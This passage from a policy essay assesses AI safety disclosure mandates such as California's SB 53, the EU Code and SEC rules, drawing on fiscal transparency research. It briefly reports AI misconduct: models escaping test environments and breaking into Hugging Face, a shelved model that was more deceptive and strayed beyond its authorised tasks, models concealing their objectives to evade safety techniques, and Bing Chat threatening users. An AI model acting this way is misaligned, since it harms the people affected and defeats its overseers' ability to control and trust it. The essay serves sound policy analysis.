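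The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025) found that the city agency responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. One reason was that complaints often failed to reach the agency. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

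The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. An enforcer's review can therefore greatly overstate compliance.

Job applicants were poorly placed to complain. Someone who never hears back from an employer can't tell whether software rejected the application, let alone whether the employer should have published an audit of the software.

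Frontier developers are much easier to watch than the city's employers because there are only a few of them, their releases attract attention, and specialists read their system cards. Near-total silence is therefore unlikely. The closer parallel is that employers could decide whether the law applied to them. AI developers make similar decisions when they judge whether an update is a "substantial" modification, or whether a tier is "practicable".

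### Conduct before and after the mandates

What developers did under voluntary commitments provides a baseline for judging whether SB 53 changed anything. Sixteen companies eventually signed the commitments that the White House announced in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded them on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half.

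Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the public had no way of knowing whether a company kept its promise. It does not prove that the company broke it, since a company might guard its weights carefully without saying how.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four others joined later. By late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 developers that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of the signatories had therefore written a framework before any American state required one.

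The frameworks were often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded them on four aspects of risk management, and the median score was between 16% and 21% on each. On governance, which includes who in a company is responsible for a risk, a developer could have scored 75% by copying the best practices of its peers, so it is hard to blame the low scores there on the difficulty of measuring AI risks. The study also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

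Some companies also found ways around their own rules. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on the MASK honesty test. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9% a week later. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so nobody could fine the company for this.

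Similar disputes have continued since the law took effect. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. It first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later said it had also run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

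In each of these cases, as in the disputes over OpenAI's models, a company said that its own rule did not apply or that it had already complied. But the Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases do not show how often companies keep their promises. Google may have done all the tests it promised without publishing the results.

Companies have produced more paperwork since the law passed. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document to comply. Gallagher considers Anthropic's document much thinner than its voluntary policy, because the document defines tiers of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards.

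The content of the frameworks shows less sign of change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, but urged the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Before SB 53, researchers had criticised the industry's frameworks for the same lack of numbers.

The law's effect would be difficult to isolate even with better data. Every major American developer does business in California, so there are no similar American developers outside the law to compare them with. Models also became much more capable in 2026, and several escaped from their test environments. A company that improved its safety practices during the year might have been reacting to these developments rather than to the law.

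### Investigations in Washington and Brussels

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as it confirmed in October. It wanted documents on their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

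The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it could have opened this inquiry without any AI disclosure law. Mandatory documents may still help investigators, who can check, for example, whether a developer tested a model in the way its system card describes.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. It had announced no such fine by early December, but that is weak evidence about how strict it will be. The Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X €120 million under another law, the Digital Services Act, for failings that included restricting researchers' access to data.

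The Commission may already know more than the public about OpenAI's missing risk tiers. According to OpenAI's framework, the results of its assessments go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the Code requires developers to submit to the Commission. If OpenAI assigned tiers to GPT-6 Astra, they may be in that report. European officials could then question the company about them without the public knowing, so some accountability may be happening in private.

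### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

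OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed tests is the kind that disclosure laws are supposed to encourage. But nothing public shows that a disclosure mandate caused it. OpenAI ran the tests itself and applied its own standard. SB 53 requires a transparency report only by the time a company releases a model, so OpenAI did not have to publish the results.

The law could have influenced the decision indirectly. OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and since January a company that breaks such a promise has risked a fine. If OpenAI had released the model, it would also have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, and any bad results would have been hard to explain to customers. A company that expects to publish its test results has more reason to fix or withhold a model that does badly.

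The timing suggests that OpenAI had other, probably stronger motives. Its models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and the attorney general was already investigating. Another model that ignored the limits of its tasks could have caused a second break-in, which would have cost far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI's internal records might show whether anyone raised SB 53 when it made the decision, but the law does not require the company to publish them.

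## How far does evidence about governments apply to AI companies?

Fiscal research is more useful for predicting how AI disclosure might fail than how it might succeed. Developers have the same reasons as finance ministries to report selectively, so the evidence on evasion applies to them fairly directly. The successes of fiscal transparency mostly depended on auditors, voters or countable money, and AI disclosure has less of all three. Disclosure rules for publicly traded companies are a closer parallel, but they protect investors rather than the people a catastrophe would hurt.

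It is unclear whether anyone has compared the two fields finding by finding. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) come fairly close in *AI and transparency*, which traces today's demands for open AI back to older ideals of open government and to a 1766 Swedish law that gave the public access to state documents. But they mainly discuss what people have meant by transparency and whose interests it serves, rather than its measured effects on budgets.

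### Who can remove or punish the people in charge

Brazilian voters could remove a mayor whose audit went badly, but the public can't vote out a chief executive. Shareholders often can, through the board, unless the founders keep control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's October filing that its founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special share. With the employees' support, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Disclosure is therefore less likely to produce accountability at an AI developer, because its leaders are less likely to lose their jobs over bad news than a mayor is over a bad audit.

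Companies are easier to punish than national governments. An attorney general can demand a company's documents, and a court can order it to change its practices. By contrast, Greece stayed in the euro and went on borrowing cheaply after its false figures were exposed in 2004. If officials use their powers, disclosure is more likely to hold a developer accountable than a finance ministry.

### Units and auditors

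Budgets are measured in money, so an analyst can add the cost of a hospital to the cost of a tank and compare the total with last year's. Accounting standards specify what each figure should include. AI risk has no such unit. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on LessWrong, describes how Anthropic's August Risk Report treats misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons separately. Anthropic set out a formal model of the first and less formal models of the other two. A reader can't add the three risks together or compare the total with one for OpenAI.

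Disclosure is less likely to work for AI developers than for governments, because omissions are harder to detect. A government's deficit should roughly match the growth of its debt, so researchers could look for hidden borrowing in Europe by comparing the two. AI developers publish few pairs of figures that have to agree, so a developer can leave out a risk without making any total look wrong.

Governments also had auditors long before researchers began to measure what audits achieve. Brazil and Puerto Rico had public audit offices with trained staff and a legal right to inspect the accounts. AI auditing is starting from almost nothing, which makes disclosure less likely to work for now. That could change as Illinois's compulsory audits create demand for AI auditors from 2028.

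### Secrets, numbers and speed

Publishing the cost of a road seldom helps anyone do harm, but publishing the details of how an AI model was tested for biological weapons risks might. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) suggests that developers publish redacted documents and give the authorities full ones. This keeps dangerous details from the public, but it makes public pressure less likely to work, since only a few officials can see all the evidence.

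The small number of developers makes disclosure more likely to work. Brazil's federal government chose by lottery which municipalities to audit, whereas a state could examine every large AI developer every year. But researchers will struggle to measure the effect, because they can't compare hundreds of audited companies with hundreds of others.

Disclosures about AI models go out of date faster than disclosures about government budgets. The Open Budget Survey accepts an audit report up to 18 months after the end of the year, by which time a developer may have replaced its best model several times. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered even that delay now quite long. Developers would have to report much more often than governments do for readers to have a chance of influencing a release.

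### Harm that may happen only once

Officials steal public money all the time, so researchers can compare how much goes missing before and after a reform. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen once or never. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year, and a disclosure law halves it to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years safely would rise only slightly:

**Without the law: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%. With the law: 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95%.**

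A decade without a catastrophe would be almost as likely if the law had done nothing. The safe years could also make people careless. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. Those flights were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

Punishment is also less useful when harm is irreversible. Mexico could order Provida to return the money it had misspent, but a court could not reverse a pandemic. And a penalty can't exceed what the company is worth, which might be far less than the damage.

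The public may also find it hard to act on a small risk. Fung and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to overestimate rare disasters but struggle to account for low probabilities when choosing a product or a job. Someone could be very worried about AI and still never use a system card to decide whether to switch chatbots.

Disclosure is therefore less likely to work if it relies on assigning blame after harm has occurred. Reports of near misses and failed tests are more promising because officials can act on them while they can still prevent harm.

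### Which fiscal findings apply

The strongest fiscal evidence mostly concerns local theft, in places such as Indonesian villages, Brazilian municipalities and Ugandan school districts. Theft is a crime, thieves know they are stealing, and an engineer or accountant can estimate how much is missing. By contrast, releasing an AI model after two weeks of testing instead of six may be legal, and experts may honestly disagree about whether it is reckless.

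In these cases, a central government was also checking or exposing officials below it. That is similar to a state sending an auditor into a company, but not to a company publishing its own safety framework.

The grades in this table are judgements based on these differences.

| Finding about governments | Does it apply to AI developers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials steal less when they expect an audit | In part | Developers also fear discovery, but auditors have no agreed measure of safety |
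| Budgets tightened when Italian mayors could no longer choose their auditors | Applies | An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient |
| Newspaper reports of school grants reduced theft in Uganda | Does not apply | The ministry exposed other officials, and parents could count the money |
| Governments that disclose more can borrow more cheaply | In part | Developers also need investors, but cheap funding doesn't show that a model is safe |
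| Open budgets go with steadier finances around elections | Does not apply | Developers don't face elections |
| Governments move borrowing to where the rules don't count it | Applies | Developers can also use thresholds, definitions and separate documents |
| Comparing deficits with debt can reveal hidden borrowing | Does not apply | AI reports have no equivalent pair of figures |
| Leaflets about officials' performance seldom change votes | Applies | The public has even less power over a company |
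| A campaign can succeed with good evidence and an official who can punish | In part | Attorneys general can punish, but outsiders can't request the confidential reports |
| Audit findings that come out too late have little effect | Applies | AI models change faster than budgets |

The findings that apply best to AI companies mostly describe obstacles to accountability, because any organisation that reports on itself is tempted to look good. The successes depended on particular institutions that AI governance mostly lacks. AI disclosure could still succeed, but the fiscal evidence gives little reason to expect success without independent auditors and officials willing to act.

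### Eight American disclosure policies

Research on rules for businesses avoids some of these problems. Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure policies by how much each had changed behaviour in the way legislators intended.

| Policy | Rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate financial reports | Highly effective | Investors used them routinely, and companies watched how investors reacted |
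| Restaurant hygiene grades | Highly effective | Customers chose cleaner restaurants |
| Mortgage lending data | Highly effective | Community groups and regulators pressed banks to lend more fairly |
| Nutrition labels | Moderately effective | Some shoppers changed their habits, but many found the labels confusing |
| Toxic emissions reports | Moderately effective | Reported emissions fell, but the effect on health was unclear |
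| Workplace chemical warnings | Moderately effective | Some employers switched to safer chemicals, but workers made little use of the warnings |
| Hospital and doctor report cards | Ineffective | Most patients ignored them |
| Notice of factory closures | Ineffective | Workers got 60 days' warning, which seldom changed the decision and gave them little help in finding new jobs |

The ratings depend on earlier studies, and researchers have since challenged one of the most famous. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the claim that Los Angeles's grades cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%, and found that better data did not support it. California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would probably have fallen anyway.

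Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original claim in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, but acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, the region the outbreak had affected. The health benefit is now doubtful unless the grades also made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner.

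Safety documents that companies write themselves can be inaccurate. Fung and colleagues cite a study of 150 safety data sheets for workplace chemicals, only 11% of which were accurate on all four subjects the researchers checked.

The mortgage rules are the most useful model for AI. Since 1975, American banks have had to disclose data about whom they lend to and where. Community groups used the data to accuse banks of discrimination. Another law required regulators to consider a bank's lending record when it applied to merge with or buy another bank, so the groups could take their complaints to an official whose approval the bank needed.

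Loans to Black home buyers rose by 94% between 1993 and 2000. A strong economy and government-backed loans, among other causes, also contributed to the rise, and one study found that most of the growth in lending to minorities came from lenders that the merger rule did not cover. The ratings may therefore overstate the effect of disclosure here as well.

Fung and colleagues conclude that disclosure can work alone on some problems, needs support from other regulation on others, and is sometimes the wrong tool. Disclosure about AI safety appears to need that support, since customers have little reason to punish a developer for risks to strangers. California's officials do not approve new models, so a watchdog cannot object during an approval process, as it can when a bank seeks to merge.

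### Disclosure to investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public already have extensive disclosure duties. They file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created after the 1929 crash. They must also announce certain major events within four business days. Many of these events must be announced only if they are "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that oversight of AI should start with this system.

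Corporate financial reporting in the United States resembles AI disclosure more closely than a national budget does. The disclosers are companies, independent accountants audit their financial statements, and a federal agency can punish false ones. Corporate reporting has had a similar problem with concealment, since Enron and WorldCom hid large debts and expenses.

The evidence that disclosure rules for companies work is mixed. Fung and colleagues describe early studies that found the American rules of the 1930s had no important effect on the quality of new shares or on share prices. A later study found that investors' average return did not change but their returns became less variable, which suggests lower risk. Leuz and Wysocki (2016) reviewed this research and stress that the costs and benefits of such rules are hard to quantify.

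So far, companies have told investors little about AI risk through the system. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 announcements related to AI by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model classified about two-thirds of them as good news, and safety rarely came up. This is partly because companies often use these forms to announce deals and financial results. In 2024, 56% of America's 500 largest companies listed AI as a risk in their annual reports, according to one analysis, but such warnings are often boilerplate.

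Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to extend its 2023 rule on cyberattacks to AI. The rule requires companies to announce a material attack within four business days and to describe each year how they manage the risk. Strauss and colleagues think it has worked, helped by strong enforcement and earlier guidance to companies. A similar rule for AI would cover events such as a model mispricing loans, or a company losing access to a model its product depends on.

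This approach would avoid the difficulties with thresholds for computing power, because a cheaply trained model would count if its failure hurt the business. But it could miss a model that escaped its developer's control without costing the company much.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue that fears of a runaway superintelligence do not belong in corporate filings. They also complain that OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed private and so avoided the SEC's reporting requirements. The threshold at which a company must register rose from 500 shareholders to 2,000 in 2012, and many employees who hold shares do not count toward it.

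### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, as it prepared to sell shares. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It covers the fears that Strauss and O'Reilly advised keeping out of such documents. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

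Some of the disclosures are more specific. Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

Investors can sue a company that hides a material risk, so Anthropic had good reason to mention every risk it could think of in its filing. A very long list can protect the company without telling readers which dangers are likely. The filing was much more precise about money. For example, it disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger, because it mentioned existential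 risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

The larger problem is that the document is written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic described the risks AI poses to its shareholders, but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of skills that can follow.

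Chakravorti suggests a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would say, for example, who checks an AI model's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's reports so far describe effort rather than results. Without an enforcer, a Public Risk Statement could easily do the same.

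### Disclosure as a way to get evidence

Casper and colleagues make the best case for AI disclosure mandates. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. They reply that much of that evidence is inside companies that have little reason to share it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

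They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their models from rules about how developers work and what they document. A lack of evidence can justify delaying the first kind, but it is a reason to adopt the second. Without such rules, companies may avoid writing down dangers because lawyers warn that these documents can help the other side in court. A mandate would require companies to keep these records, and courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors.

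Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that documentation is a burden. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work. The second is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information.

The case for disclosure mandates is strongest when a law produces information that nobody would otherwise have. SB 53 only partly does this, because it lets developers decide which tests to run. Uganda's experience suggests that governments should also collect their own evidence, since only a survey of schools revealed the theft of school grants there.

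### Disclosure as a substitute for limits

Some critics worry that disclosure takes the place of stronger rules. Aula and Erkkilä warn that selective transparency can let companies avoid real accountability by giving users a false sense of security. They add that most people lack the knowledge or resources to challenge what they read.

California's history gives this view only limited support. Newsom had already vetoed the stricter bill, so SB 53 did not displace it, and his administration has since proposed binding safety standards.

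Binding rules may also need disclosure. European deficit limits led to more hidden borrowing where budgets were hard to read, and a strict safety standard could likewise lead AI developers to hide violations if officials couldn't see what they were doing.

### Disclosure as a cost

Other critics think that mandates cost too much and achieve too little. Perault makes this argument in *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. A large company has lawyers to check its disclosures for mistakes, but a start-up may have no lawyers. If each state has its own rules, the cost rises further and the largest companies gain an advantage.

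This is a good reason to exempt small companies, and the state laws largely do, because few start-ups come close to the laws' thresholds for computing power and revenue.

Perault proposes a short fact sheet for each new model, listing details such as the model's release date, supported languages, training data cutoff and scores on standard tests. SB 53 already requires some of this information from smaller frontier developers. A fact sheet would help people choose a chatbot, but it would not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

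Perault's constitutional objection is harder to answer. The First Amendment limits when the government can force a company to speak. A federal appeals court blocked a California rule requiring online companies to assess how their services might expose children to harm, even though the assessments went only to the government. The same court also blocked a law requiring social media companies to report on their content policies. Perault argues that predictions about AI risk are just as subjective as those assessments and reports. xAI has made a related First Amendment argument against California's training-data law.

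Courts are more willing to accept disclosure mandates when the required information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the mandate is not too burdensome. A rule requiring developers to publish their results on specified tests would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring their opinion of catastrophic risk. Readers would also find the results easier to check.
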